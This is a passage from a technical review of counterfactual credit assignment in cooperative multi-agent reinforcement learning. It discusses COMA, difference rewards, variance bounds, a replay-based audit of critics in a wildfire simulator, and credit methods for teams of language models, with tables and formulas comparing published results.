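Computing the sum requires a value for each of the agent's actions. COMA's critic takes the teammates' actions as an input and outputs one value for each action of agent $i$, so a single pass through the network produces every value used in the formula. A network with one output per joint action would be far too large. For a soldier with 36 actions, COMA's critic has 36 outputs instead of up to $10^{42}$.

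At (B,B) in the running game, with both agents flipping coins, each agent's advantage is $8 - (1+8)/2 = 3.5$. Unlike a per-agent utility in value factorization, this advantage is the difference between two expected returns of the team, and anyone with a simulator could check both. But it measures how an action compares with the agent's usual behaviour, not how much the agent matters. If agent 1 always plays B, its advantage is zero, even though switching to A would reduce the team's return by 7.

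The baseline doesn't change the average update, so it can't change which policies the team settles on if the updates are accurate. Foerster and colleagues prove that COMA converges to a local optimum under standard conditions. With payoffs of 2, 1, 1 and 8, (A,A) is a local optimum, so COMA can get stuck there just as VDN can.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in battles from the original StarCraft, with three to five units per side. They limited each unit's view to its firing range, which cut the win rate of a simple hand-written strategy on one map from 98% to 66%. The table gives average win rates over 35 runs.

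| Map | Separate critics (better of two versions) | Central critic, state values only | Central critic, shared baseline | COMA | Hand-written strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56% | 83% | 83% | 87% | 35% |
| 5 marines | 63% | 67% | 71% | 81% | 66% |
| 5 wraiths | 57% | 65% | 76% | 82% | 70% |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27% | 36% | 39% | 47% | 63% |

The shared-baseline method also learns $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ but subtracts the state's value for every agent, so comparing it with COMA isolates the effect of the counterfactual baseline. COMA did better on all four maps, by 4 to 10 points, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap on every map except 5 wraiths. Foerster and colleagues therefore seem to go too far in calling the result a strong sign that the counterfactual baseline is crucial. On most maps, centralising the critic brought a larger gain than the counterfactual baseline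 did.

### Learning the reward instead of the return

COMA's critic is hard to train accurately because its targets include its own changing predictions, and the baseline uses its values for actions that the agents may rarely have tried. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) applies the subtraction to the reward instead. Its method, Dr.Reinforce, computes each agent's aristocrat utility at every step and uses the discounted sum of these utilities in place of the return. When the reward function is unknown, a variant, Dr.ReinforceR, trains a network to predict the reward from the state and joint action. This is ordinary regression, because the targets are rewards that the team received.

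"Difference Rewards Policy Gradients" compares the methods on two tasks on a ten-by-ten grid, with ten runs each. In one, rovers spread out to cover landmarks, and in the other, predators try to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. Dr.Reinforce, which used the exact reward function, learned good policies for every team size. Dr.ReinforceR matched it with three rovers and fell behind with more, but still beat COMA. With five or eight predators, COMA did worse than agents that learned independently.

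Castellini and colleagues then compared the networks' predictions with true values. For COMA's critic, they estimated the true values by running the policies 100 times from each sampled state and joint action. They tested the networks on situations that the trained teams had met and on situations drawn at random from the whole task. Relative to the range of possible values, the critic's errors were larger than the reward network's, especially in the rover task, where the critic overestimated most values. With many predators, the critic became quite accurate, but the policy it was evaluating was a poor one that the team had already settled on. With more rovers, the reward network's errors grew on the randomly drawn situations, which the baseline depends on.

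A reward is easier to learn than a return, but the difference in rewards omits an action's effect on later rewards. In the earlier example, agent 1 opens a door so that agent 2 can collect a token worth 10 on the next step. Opening the door earns nothing immediately, so agent 1's difference reward is zero on the first step. On the second step, the team earns 10 whatever agent 1 does, so agent 1's difference reward is zero again. Dr.Reinforce therefore gives agent 1 no incentive to open the door. An accurate COMA critic would assign a value of 10 to opening the door and 0 to leaving it shut, so opening it would have an advantage of 5 if agent 1 chose each action with probability 0.5.

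The paper's proof that the method leaves the gradient unbiased assumes that the whole subtracted sum is independent of the agent's action. But later terms in the sum depend on later states, which that action affects, so the proof holds only for one-step tasks. Ignoring this dependence may do little harm in the rover task, because a step towards an uncovered landmark can improve the reward immediately.

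### How the noise grows with the team

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, worked out how much noise teammates add. They compare two estimates of agent $i$'s gradient. One multiplies the score by the joint action-value $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$, and the other by its average over the teammates' actions. Assuming exact critics, the first has a variance that exceeds the second's by at most

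$$\frac{B_i^2}{1-\gamma^2} \sum_{j \ne i} \epsilon_j^2,$$

where $B_i$ is the largest size of agent $i$'s score and $\epsilon_j$ the largest size of agent $j$'s advantage. There is one term per teammate, so the bound grows linearly with the size of the team. With COMA's baseline, the corresponding bound is $(\epsilon_i B_i)^2/(1-\gamma^2)$, which doesn't depend on the number of agents.

These are upper limits, but a team can reach the first one. In the earlier team of 100, each agent adds or subtracts 1 by coin flip. Agent 1's score is ±0.5, and its 99 teammates add a variance of $0.25 \times 99 = 24.75$ to a gradient whose mean is 0.5. That added variance equals the bound for a one-step task. Subtracting COMA's baseline leaves ±1 for agent 1's own action, so every sample of the gradient is 0.5 and its variance is zero.

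COMA's baseline still isn't the best one, because it doesn't minimise the noise from the agent's own random choices. Kuba and colleagues derive the baseline that does:

$$b^*(s,\mathbf{a}_{-i}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a_i}\bigl[Q(s,\mathbf{a})\,\lVert \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \rVert^2\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_{a_i}\bigl[\lVert \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \rVert^2\bigr]}.$$

COMA's baseline weights each action by its probability. The optimal baseline also weights it by the squared size of its score, which is large for rare actions. Computing the score for all of a network's parameters would be slow, so practical implementations use the score with respect to the network's final outputs.

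Suppose agent 1 plays B 95% of the time in the running game, and agent 2 has just played B. Agent 1's two possible payoffs are 8 and 1.

| Baseline | Value | Advantage of B | Advantage of A | Push on $\theta$ after B | Push on $\theta$ after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | 7.65 | 0.35 | −6.65 | 0.02 | 6.32 |
| Optimal | 1.35 | 6.65 | −0.35 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With COMA's baseline, agent 1's policy barely changes in nineteen rounds out of twenty and changes a lot in the twentieth. With the optimal baseline, every round produces the same update. With either baseline, the average update is 0.33 and the two actions' advantages differ by 7. But the credit for playing B is 0.35 with COMA's baseline and 6.65 with the optimal one. The baseline determines the level of an advantage, just as the default action determines the level of a difference reward, and here the best baseline is the one that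 reduces noise the most.

With more than two actions, some noise remains. In Kuba and colleagues' example, an agent has three actions with values of 2, 1 and 100 and takes the first action 80% of the time. The optimal baseline lowers the variance by about a third compared with COMA's. Kuba and colleagues also added the optimal baseline to COMA and to a multi-agent version of PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and reported more stable training and better results on StarCraft maps and simulated robots. The gradient's size varied about two-thirds less on one StarCraft map, but only about 9% less for a running robot controlled by six agents.

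### Continuous actions and luck

COMA's baseline averages over a list of possible actions, which doesn't exist for a continuous action such as a steering angle. An algorithm could average over sampled angles instead, but Huang (2027), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, objects that the critic may be unreliable for angles the agent has seldom tried. Huang's method, SAFE, replaces the agent's action with a default action drawn at random from that agent's stored experience. The default doesn't have to be chosen by hand, and it comes closer to what the agent usually does as training continues.

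In a highway simulator with three cars and two oncoming obstacles, SAFE had a collision rate of 6.7%, compared with 99.3% for COMA. Most of that gap is weak evidence about credit assignment, because SAFE could steer by any angle while COMA had to choose among five manoeuvres, such as changing lane or slowing down. A fairer test compared SAFE with alternatives that also steered continuously, including COMA with sampled angles and a default of driving straight ahead. Only SAFE did well, although each method had just three runs.

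Huang's explanation is less convincing than the result. Huang argues that sampled actions bias the gradient, but a baseline computed from an action drawn independently of the one taken doesn't bias it, even if the critic's value for that action is wrong. An inaccurate baseline does add noise, but averaging over more samples should reduce the part that comes from sampling. Huang found that averaging 30 to 100 stored actions worked worse than using one, which the theory of baselines doesn't explain.

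Luck is another source of noise, because two runs with the same actions can end differently. An agent that compares its result with a fresh simulation may be comparing a lucky run with an unlucky one. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) compares each real outcome with what other actions would have led to under the same luck. This baseline is unbiased as long as the counterfactual outcomes are exact, because the agent's action doesn't influence the luck. If a learned model predicts those outcomes, the size of its errors limits the bias.

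To each agent, its teammates' actions are a source of randomness in the reward. In one experiment, each agent sees a whole number from −10 to 10 and has to name it, and the team's reward is minus the sum of the squared errors. Ordinary policy gradients got much worse as the number of agents grew. The new method generally did better with exact counterfactuals than with fresh simulations, but it needed three extra plays per agent for every real play. A learned model removed the need for these extra plays and, for the same number of real plays, did better than an earlier method designed for noisy tasks.

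The experiment is a favourable case because the reward is a sum, so an agent's model can take the teammates' part from what actually happened and predict only the agent's own part. The theory guarantees less noise than fresh simulations only if luck matters much more than the way luck and actions interact, about 3.4 times as much with one counterfactual per real outcome. In the running game, where the luck is agent 2's coin flip, the ratio is only 1.3, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

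### The case for giving every agent the same advantage

All these methods assume that giving each agent separate credit is worth the extra work. The most popular argument against this assumption is the success of MAPPO, an algorithm that the 2022 paper *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* made well known. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, limits how far a single update can move the policy. It computes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and stops rewarding further change once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. MAPPO applies this to every agent and, in the form that Kuba and colleagues give, multiplies each agent's ratio by the same joint advantage. In the running game with coin-flipping agents, both agents therefore get an advantage of −1.5 after (A,B), although agent 2 chose correctly.

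This can work because a shared baseline, like COMA's, leaves the average gradient unchanged. Separate credit therefore only reduces noise, which collecting more data also does. In the team of 100, about 400 plays bring the standard error of agent 1's gradient down to half its mean, and a fast simulator can easily supply that many. In return for the extra data, MAPPO needs only a value for each state and never has to predict the results of actions that nobody took. COMA's smaller variance is guaranteed only with an exact critic, and Castellini and colleagues' test shows that a learned critic can be far from exact.

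*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports benchmark results that give some support to this view. Kim, Byeon and colleagues trained teams on five battles in SMAX, a fast reimplementation of the StarCraft testbed, against opponents with varying strategies. They measured win rates against those opponents and against new ones, with eight runs per battle in each of three settings. The methods tested included their own, LEICA, but not COMA.

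| Method | Opponents from training | New opponents |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 61.0% | 34.5% |
| QMIX | 58.1% | 33.9% |
| SHAQ | 19.3% | 13.8% |
| LEICA | 78.2% | 59.5% |

MAPPO, which does not compute separate credit for each agent, did about as well as QMIX and far better than SHAQ, which is based on Shapley values. With the fewest training opponents, where MAPPO did best, SHAQ won only 2.5% of battles. SHAQ's poor results may have more to do with its settings than with its credits.

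LEICA adds a separate reward for each agent to MAPPO. A learned model predicts how much an agent's action will change certain parts of the state, such as the agent's position, and LEICA subtracts the average change under that agent's policy. It gives more weight to changes that are likely to affect the opponent's next action or the value of the state. In the middle setting, a version of LEICA won 76.0% of battles against training opponents. It won 59.4% without the added reward and 29.2% with the reward but without the counterfactual comparison, while MAPPO won 53.7%. So an individual reward can help even when agents share an advantage, and a badly designed one can make performance much worse. But LEICA rewards agents for changing the state, so these rewards don't measure how much each agent contributed to the return.

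### Help that nobody sees

*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) presents a small task on which both counterfactual and shared advantages fail. Two agents on a grid each get a small reward for opening their own door, and both get a larger reward if both doors are open. They have only one key, so the agent that uses it first has to drop it for the other. Agents see only the squares around them, and one that finds the key can't tell whether its teammate left it there.

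With every method tested, the agents opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Agents trained with COMA, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN almost completely stopped dropping the key, and even became bad at opening their own doors. MAPPO agents kept opening their own doors but rarely got the joint reward. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help. When each agent also saw its own last action, simple policy-gradient agents that learned separately began to succeed, though unreliably, while COMA and MAPPO still failed.

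Malenfant and Richards suspect that shared value estimates obscure the useful signal with noise from agents that received no reward. COMA also has a simpler problem. Dropping the key helps only if the teammate later finds it and opens the second door. While that almost never happens, an accurate critic assigns almost no advantage to dropping the key, so a better baseline can't make the agent learn to do it. The task is a slightly unfair test of COMA and value factorization because it gives individual rewards as well as a joint one, while these methods assume a single reward shared by the team.

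Malenfant and Richards made the separate learners more reliable by adding a term to the gradient for how the joint reward depends on policies that are still changing. The version that worked best uses only the agent's own policy, but someone must first split the reward into individual and joint parts.

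## Testing learned credit against replayed outcomes

COMA's learned critic avoids the extra simulator runs that difference rewards need. Researchers usually judge such a critic by how well it predicts the team's return or how well the resulting team performs. Neither check shows whether the critic gives an individual action the right credit. Castellini and colleagues came closer by comparing a COMA critic's values with simulated returns. But credit is a difference between values, and that difference can be much smaller than the errors in the values.

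### How accurate returns can hide wrong credit

Suppose each round of the running game comes with a bonus of 0 or 100, with equal probability. The critic and both agents see the bonus in advance but cannot change it. If both agents choose their actions by coin flip, the payoff has a variance of 10.25 and the bonus has a variance of 2,500, so nearly all the variation in the return comes from the bonus.

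The table compares four critics. R² is the share of the variation in returns that the predictions explain. The last column applies COMA's formula to agent 1's action B when agent 2 also plays B.

| What the critic predicts | R² | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus plus the true payoff | 1 | 3.5 |
| Bonus plus 2.5, whatever the agents do | 0.996 | 0 |
| Bonus plus the payoff, with (A,A) and (B,B) swapped | 0.987 | −0.5 |
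| Bonus plus a payoff four times as far from 2.5 | 0.963 | 14 |

The last three critics all predict returns very well, but their credit is respectively zero, of the wrong sign, and four times too large. Removing the bonus would leave their errors unchanged but lower their R² to 0, −2.1 and −8.

Differences this small occur in real tasks too. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that in the Atari game Seaquest, the best action was worth on average about 0.04 more than the second best, while the average state was worth about 15. An error of 0.3% of the value can change which action looks best.

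A second problem is that the training data only include outcomes for actions the agents took. Suppose agent 1 plays B 95% of the time, and the records include (B,B) but not (A,B). A critic that predicts 8 for (B,B) fits those records perfectly, whatever it predicts for (A,B). If it predicts the true payoff of 1 for (A,B), agent 1's credit for B is 0.35. If it predicts 101, the credit is −4.65. In general, raising the prediction for an untried action $b$ by $\lambda$ leaves the training loss unchanged but subtracts $\pi_i(b \mid h_i)\,\lambda$ from the credit for the action taken.

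Moghaddasi proves this for a critic that can set the value of every joint action separately. A neural network can't do that, because changing one prediction usually changes others. What it learns from other data therefore limits what it predicts for untried actions, but nothing ensures that those predictions are right.

### Replaying a fire with the same luck

Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator, FLARE, lets researchers check credit directly. A fire starts in a small patch of a 64-by-64 grid and spreads at random for up to 100 steps. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight it. At every step, each of the eight agents picks one of 20 actions, which combine five movement options with four suppression options. A hand crew can clear the fuel from one cell and a bulldozer from up to three. An aircraft can wet nine cells at once, but only if it has water, no ground crew is next to the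 target, and no random no-fly period is active. The shared reward is the negative of the burning added at each step. The final burn score is each cell's burning time, capped and averaged over the map, so lower is better.

Eight agents with 20 actions each have 25.6 billion joint actions, while a training run has only about 375,000 steps. The critic therefore has to extrapolate the outcome of almost every alternative.

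FLARE can save any moment of a fire, including the state of the random number generator, and run it again with a different action. Both runs then use the same random draws, a technique called common random numbers. For two outcomes $G$ and $G'$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(G - G') = \mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(G') - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G, G').$$

If the same luck moves both outcomes in the same direction, their covariance is positive and their difference is less noisy. Suppose luck changes the burned area with a standard deviation of 100 cells, and a crew always saves two cells. A single pair of runs with shared luck then gives a difference of exactly two cells, while it would take 20,000 pairs with separate luck to bring the standard error down to one cell.

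Moghaddasi measured the benefit of shared random draws at 32 saved moments, under a slightly earlier version of the rules, by replaying one step with and without each agent's suppression. The variance of the measured effect was 934 times larger with separate draws than with shared ones. That ratio includes agents that had treated no cells, whose effect under shared draws is always zero. Among agents whose suppression changed how the team treated the map, the ratio was still 677. Suppression can never increase burning in FLARE, but 47% of the measurements with separate draws showed an increase.

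The benefit isn't always this large. In the running game, the luck comes from agent 2's coin flip. If both runs use the same flip, agent 1's switch from A to B adds 1 or 7, and this difference has a variance of 9. If agent 2 flips again for the second run, the variance is 12.5. But if agent 1's payoffs for A were 1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1, the outcome that raises B's payoff would lower A's, and sharing the flip would raise the variance to 16. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) also gives a counterexample to the claim that shared randomness always reduces variance.

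### Training on replayed credit

Moghaddasi used replay to compute a difference reward at every training step. The simulator repeats the step without the agent's fire suppression, and the agent's reward is the burning that its suppression prevented. Two agents that treat the same cell in the same way both get no reward, because the same amount would burn if only one of them were removed. Moving earns no reward by itself, but MAPPO adds up later rewards, so an agent that walks to the fire gets credit for the burning it then prevents.

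The experiment compared this reward with the shared reward and with a local reward that counts how many cells an agent treats that are burning or next to a burning cell. A fourth version replaced MAPPO's advantage with COMA's, computed with a critic that also took every agent's position, water and timers as input. Each method had eight training runs, and the trained teams then fought the same thirty new fires. Each score is the average of the middle four runs. The last column gives scores for a variant in which ground crews must refill their water and cleared strips may also start from burned ground.

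| What each agent learns from | Burn score | 95% interval | Burn score under changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 26.6% | 26.1–26.9% | 21.2% |
| Local reward | 24.7% | 24.0–25.8% | 17.5% |
| Replayed difference reward | 20.9% | 19.1–22.8% | 11.3% |
| COMA-style learned credit | 27.0% | 26.6–27.4% | Not tested |

The difference reward beat both the shared and the local reward in all eight pairs of runs with the same random seed. This is good evidence for measuring an agent's effect, since only the reward changed. The local reward is also individual, but an agent receives it for working near the fire even when that work saves nothing.

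The result for learned credit is harder to interpret because four of its eight policies had stopped learning. The policy network gives each action a score, and the program limits these scores to between −10 and 10. Once all the scores are outside that range, small changes to the network no longer affect the policy, so the gradient is zero. Two of the policies ended up taking the same action everywhere.

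Moghaddasi tried several repairs. Removing the limit on the scores gave a burn score of 27.3%, worse than a newly trained shared-reward team in all eight pairs. Another repair also trained the critic on actions the agents had not taken, by replaying them for one step. That lowered the burn score to 26.9%, still worse than the shared reward in every pair. In a trial with three seeds, giving each agent type its own critic output didn't help either.

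So the frozen policies probably don't explain the whole failure. But the repairs don't rule out that a better critic would work, because the added replays covered only one step and the critic's own predictions supplied the value of everything after it.

### How large the critics' credit was

To test the critics, Moghaddasi took eight saved moments for each critic and replayed every agent's 20 possible actions to the end of the episode. Each action had sixteen replays, and all 20 actions used the same random draws. Teammates kept their actions for the current step and then followed their trained policies. Moghaddasi averaged the outcomes for each action and applied COMA's formula to get a replay credit to compare with the critic's.

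The four critics came from the runs whose policies had not frozen. The table gives typical sizes and errors as root mean squares, in thousandths of a unit of return.

| Critic | R² for returns | Typical return error | Typical credit error | Typical replay credit | Credit error ÷ replay credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0.95 | 11.7 | 1.26 | 0.143 | 8.8 |
| Seed 4 | 0.91 | 15.9 | 1.79 | 0.120 | 14.9 |
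| Seed 7 | 0.95 | 11.6 | 1.12 | 0.072 | 15.6 |
| Seed 8 | 0.94 | 13.4 | 2.09 | 0.171 | 12.2 |

The return errors are about 80 to 160 times as large as the credit the critics have to estimate. Much of the error is the same for all of an agent's actions and cancels when we subtract, but the remaining error is so large that giving every action zero credit would have been far more accurate. The credit the critics estimated was also about 9 to 16 times as large as the replay credit.

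The true ratio is probably higher, because noise makes the replay credit look larger than it is. If the true credit is 0.05 and the noise is 0.15, the measured size is about $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.15^2} = 0.16$. Four times as many replays would halve the noise and reduce the measured size to 0.09. With 64 replays per action, the ratios in FLARE rose to between 20 and 42 at earlier moments in the episode.

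In 19 to 47 of the 64 cases (eight agents at eight moments) for each critic, no choice of action changed the outcome in any of the sixteen replays, mostly because seven of the eight moments came late in the episode. The critics still gave different actions different credit in these cases.

Size alone may not matter for learning, however. PPO rescales the advantages in each batch, so multiplying all of them by 20 would have no effect. Learning then depends on which actions get more credit than others, and the evidence on that is weaker.

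Each critic ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, with a median rank correlation between agents of 0.98 to 0.99. This is suspicious because the same action number can mean clearing a strip for a crew and dropping water for an aircraft. Untrained critics with the same design had equally similar rankings, so training had not taught the critics to distinguish the agents. However, rankings that differ more between agents aren't necessarily better. When Moghaddasi combined separate outputs with replayed training data, the correlation fell to between 0.14 and 0.30, but the burn score was still 26.9%.

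Replay could not establish the correct ranking. For all four critics, the rank correlation between their credit and the replay credit was close to zero, but the replay credit was so noisy that even a perfect critic could have scored that badly. Moghaddasi raised the number of replays to 256 per action for one critic, but the result still missed the precision threshold set in advance. Shared randomness helps much less here than in the one-step test, probably because a different action changes what the agents see and do for the rest of the episode.

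The audit therefore shows that these critics predicted returns well but badly exaggerated credit. It doesn't show that they ranked the actions incorrectly, or that the exaggeration caused the poor training results. It covers only one simulator and one family of critics. Ten critics trained under the earlier rules made the same kind of error, although at least half of their policies had frozen.

### What this implies for per-agent utilities

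FLARE's audit did not include VDN, QMIX or any other factored method, so it doesn't show how large their errors are. The reasons for distrusting return accuracy apply to them because they also learn from the team's return.

With the 0-or-100 bonus and coin-flip data, the best VDN fit to the running example has an R² of 0.999. But its gap between B and A is 4, while the true difference is either 1 or 7.

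Factorization limits what a model can predict for untried joint actions, but it can force a wrong prediction. Suppose the records contain every joint action except (B,B), with a payoff of 0 for (A,A) and 1 for both (A,B) and (B,A). A sum of utilities fits these payoffs perfectly and must predict $1 + 1 - 0 = 2$ for (B,B), where the true payoff is 8. An unrestricted critic could predict any value for (B,B).

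We could test a factored model by changing one agent's action in replay and comparing the change in $Q_{tot}$ with the change in return. In VDN, though not in QMIX, this would also test the differences between an agent's utilities for different actions. It could not test the level of a single utility in either method.

### Other tests of learned credit

Critics can also underestimate differences in value. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied language models that solve mathematics problems and receive one reward at the end. They estimated the chance of success at each point in an answer by having the model complete the answer from there many times. That chance often changed sharply within an answer, while the critic's prediction stayed nearly flat, even though its predictions distinguished good answers from bad ones overall.

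Part of the cause is that every position in an answer has the same training target, the final reward $R$. If $v_t$ is the prediction at position $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average over all $T$ positions, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2.$$

The last term penalises any variation within the answer. Training the critic at only three well-separated positions per answer reduced its error and improved the resulting models. *Digi-Q* (2025), on agents that operate a phone or computer screen, describes a more extreme failure, in which the output of one version of an action-value critic hardly changed with the action.

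Difference rewards have done better in direct tests. *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues, 2023) used them to measure each agent's contribution in tasks where the true individual rewards or Shapley values were available. The measure correlated strongly with both.

A critic can be useful even when it disagrees with sampled outcomes. In *Trust the Critic More* (2026), advantages from a language model's critic had a correlation of only 0.39 with advantages from final rewards, but training on the critic's advantages worked better. A single final reward depends heavily on luck, so it is a poor standard for judging the critic.

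Averages over many replays are a better standard, though the order they give can also be unreliable. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) tested this with a language-model agent doing simulated household tasks. Zhang measured the credit for 172 decisions twice, each time with a separate set of sixteen replays per action. The two sets of measurements had an ordinary correlation of 0.74 but a rank correlation of only 0.33. They mostly agreed about the few large effects and much less about the order of the rest. The order was more stable among decisions from the same episode, where the two sets agreed on 103 of the 150 untied pairs.

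Using the same random draws across replays can help here too. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer questions with a search tool, then replayed each episode with one decision changed and the later random draws kept the same. This reduced the share of decisions whose credit had the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9%.

In some teams, replay can also determine how credits rank. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for two cooperating language models, credit from four replays had a rank correlation of 0.69 with credit from a separate set of sixteen, compared with only 0.29 for a learned critic.

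## Counterfactual credit in teams of language models

In a team of language models, one model might write a plan, a second use it to solve the problem, and a third check the result. Training often gives the whole team a single score for the final answer. If the answer is wrong, the score doesn't show whether the plan was bad or the second model misread a good one.

In a team of language models, an action is a whole message, so an algorithm can't list every alternative and average over them, as COMA does in StarCraft. The agents also act in turn rather than all at once, and each reads what earlier ones wrote. But returning to an earlier moment to replay it is often easier. Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator has to save every agent's position, water and timers, while many teams of language models need only the text so far.

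### One score for every message

A common shared-score method, MAGRPO, runs the team several times on the same question and subtracts the average score across those runs from each run's score. Every agent in a run then learns from the same difference, as *MAS-OPD* (2026) describes.

The signal is just as coarse within a message. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the single-agent version gives every token (a word or part of a word) in a run the same advantage.

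In one experiment, four models were asked in turn which material spreads out to fill a larger container. The first and last correctly chose air, and the other two chose water. The team scored 0.5, just below its group's average, so all four models got an advantage of −0.016. Training on this advantage made the two correct models slightly less likely to give their answers.

The group average is also a doubtful standard for agents that act later. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) notes that a fair comparison needs responses to the same prompt, but a later agent's prompt contains earlier messages, which differ between runs. Its method therefore generates several messages from the same prompt at each turn and compares them. According to Chen and colleagues, it scores each message immediately and continues only from the best, so it needs a way to check intermediate work.

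*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that MAGRPO doesn't directly address free-riding. An agent that contributes nothing still gets a positive advantage whenever its team does better than average. The survey also describes a method that normalises advantages separately for each agent, which makes training more stable but still doesn't show which agents contributed.

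### Removing an agent

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, study a pair of models. A Thinker writes out its reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. For each run of the pair, their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer the question alone. The Thinker's raw credit is

$$\Delta = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}}.$$

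This is a difference reward with silence as the default action. CCPO rescales the raw credits using running averages, squeezes them between −1 and 1, and then normalises them across runs on the same question.

The Solver needs a different rule because without the Solver there is no answer to score. It learns from a weighted average of the joint and solo scores, with more weight on the joint score if the Thinker has helped in the past.

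Suppose the pair answers a question correctly in runs 1 and 2 but not in runs 3 and 4, and the Solver alone is correct in runs 1 and 3. The Thinker's raw credits are 0, 1, −1 and 0. Its messages in runs 1 and 2 both led to correct answers, but only the second gets positive credit. The difference comes from the separate runs of the Solver alone, which used neither message.

Averaging the four solo scores would remove this luck, but CCPO would then subtract the same number from all four joint scores. Normalising within the group would cancel that number, leaving the ordinary shared-score advantage. The solo runs can therefore show how much the Thinker helps on a question, but not which of its messages were better.

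Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo score leaves the average gradient unchanged, and that it reduces noise if the solo score is a better baseline than zero. But shared-score training already subtracts the group's average, which is usually a much better baseline than zero.

They trained pairs on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested them on several benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of these.

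| Base model | MATH500, shared score | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared score | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

CCPO was ahead on MATH500 with all four models, but only by 1 to 2.2 points. The differences on AMC23 were larger, but CCPO was ahead with some models and behind with others. Each result comes from a single run, and CCPO used extra solo answers. With a different optimiser and Olmo 3 7B as the base model, CCPO scored 84.4% on MATH500, compared with 87.0% for the shared score.

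Removing the Thinker from three of the trained pairs lowered their MATH500 accuracy by only 1.4 to 4.6 points. The Solver could answer most of these questions alone, so the Thinker could receive little credit.

### Replacing one message

Chen and colleagues assign credit by keeping the agent and changing its message. They object that removing an agent measures the value of its presence, not the value of its message. Removal also gives later agents a prompt they would rarely or never see in a normal run. This shifts the credit of every message the agent could have written at that point by the same amount, and more runs don't reduce the shift. The ranking of those messages by credit stays the same, but comparisons between agents can be wrong.

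They measured the shift on 150 questions with a team of three. On 52 of these questions, the first agent's message strongly influenced the final answer, and the alternative messages had different estimated values. Removing the message on those 52 questions lowered the success rate by only 0.02 on average. Having a message can therefore add almost nothing to the success rate even where the choice of message seems to matter. However, each message was replayed only four times, so some of the estimated differences were probably luck.

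Their method, C3, works as follows:

1. Freeze all the agents' policies, run the team and record the text.
2. Restore the text up to one agent's turn and have that agent write several alternative messages.
3. Let the remaining agents finish the run from each alternative, once or several times, and average the final scores.
4. Compare each alternative's average with that of the others.

With $m$ alternatives, equal numbers of replays and an average score of $\hat Q_k$ for alternative $k$, the credit of alternative $k$ is

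$$\hat A_k = \hat Q_k - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{l \ne k}\hat Q_l.$$

C3 doesn't need a critic, since every number in the formula comes from scores the team received. Chen and colleagues call the credit exact because it is right on average, but it is still noisy when there are few replays. C3 also requires the recorded text to include everything that affects the rest of the run. If an agent has edited a file or changed a web page, restoring the text doesn't undo the change.

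For a team of two, C3 samples two plans and has the second agent write four solutions to each. Suppose three solutions to plan 1 are correct and one solution to plan 2 is correct. Plan 1 gets a credit of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and plan 2 gets −0.5. Each correct solution to plan 1 gets 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, because two of the other three are also correct. The correct solution to plan 2 gets 1. With a shared score, a correct solution to either plan would get 0.5.

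If both plans led to a correct answer half the time, their credits would have a standard deviation of 0.35 by chance, so a credit of 0.5 is weak evidence that plan 1 is better. C3 relies on many such comparisons during training.

Credit gets harder to measure in longer chains of agents. Chen and colleagues sampled four alternatives for the first agent's message, replayed each four times, and ranked the alternatives twice, once from each half of the replays. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.64 for a chain of two agents, 0.16 for three and 0.01 for ten. The correlation fell mainly because the alternatives differed less in value. In the chain of ten, the first agent only restates the problem, so it hardly matters which version the others read.

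They then trained two-agent teams on mathematics problems, using Qwen3 4B and five training runs per method. With each message limited to 512 tokens, accuracy on MATH500 was 82.8% with C3, 74.5% with MAGRPO and 69.3% with MAPPO. The differences between C3 and MAGRPO on three other benchmarks were small or uncertain.

With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model scored 88.5% before training and 89.5% after training with C3. Much of C3's eight-point lead over MAGRPO may therefore come from learning to fit solutions into 512 tokens. In this test, with one team trained per method, MAPPO reached 88.9%, and MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training became unstable and its accuracy fell to 1.9%.

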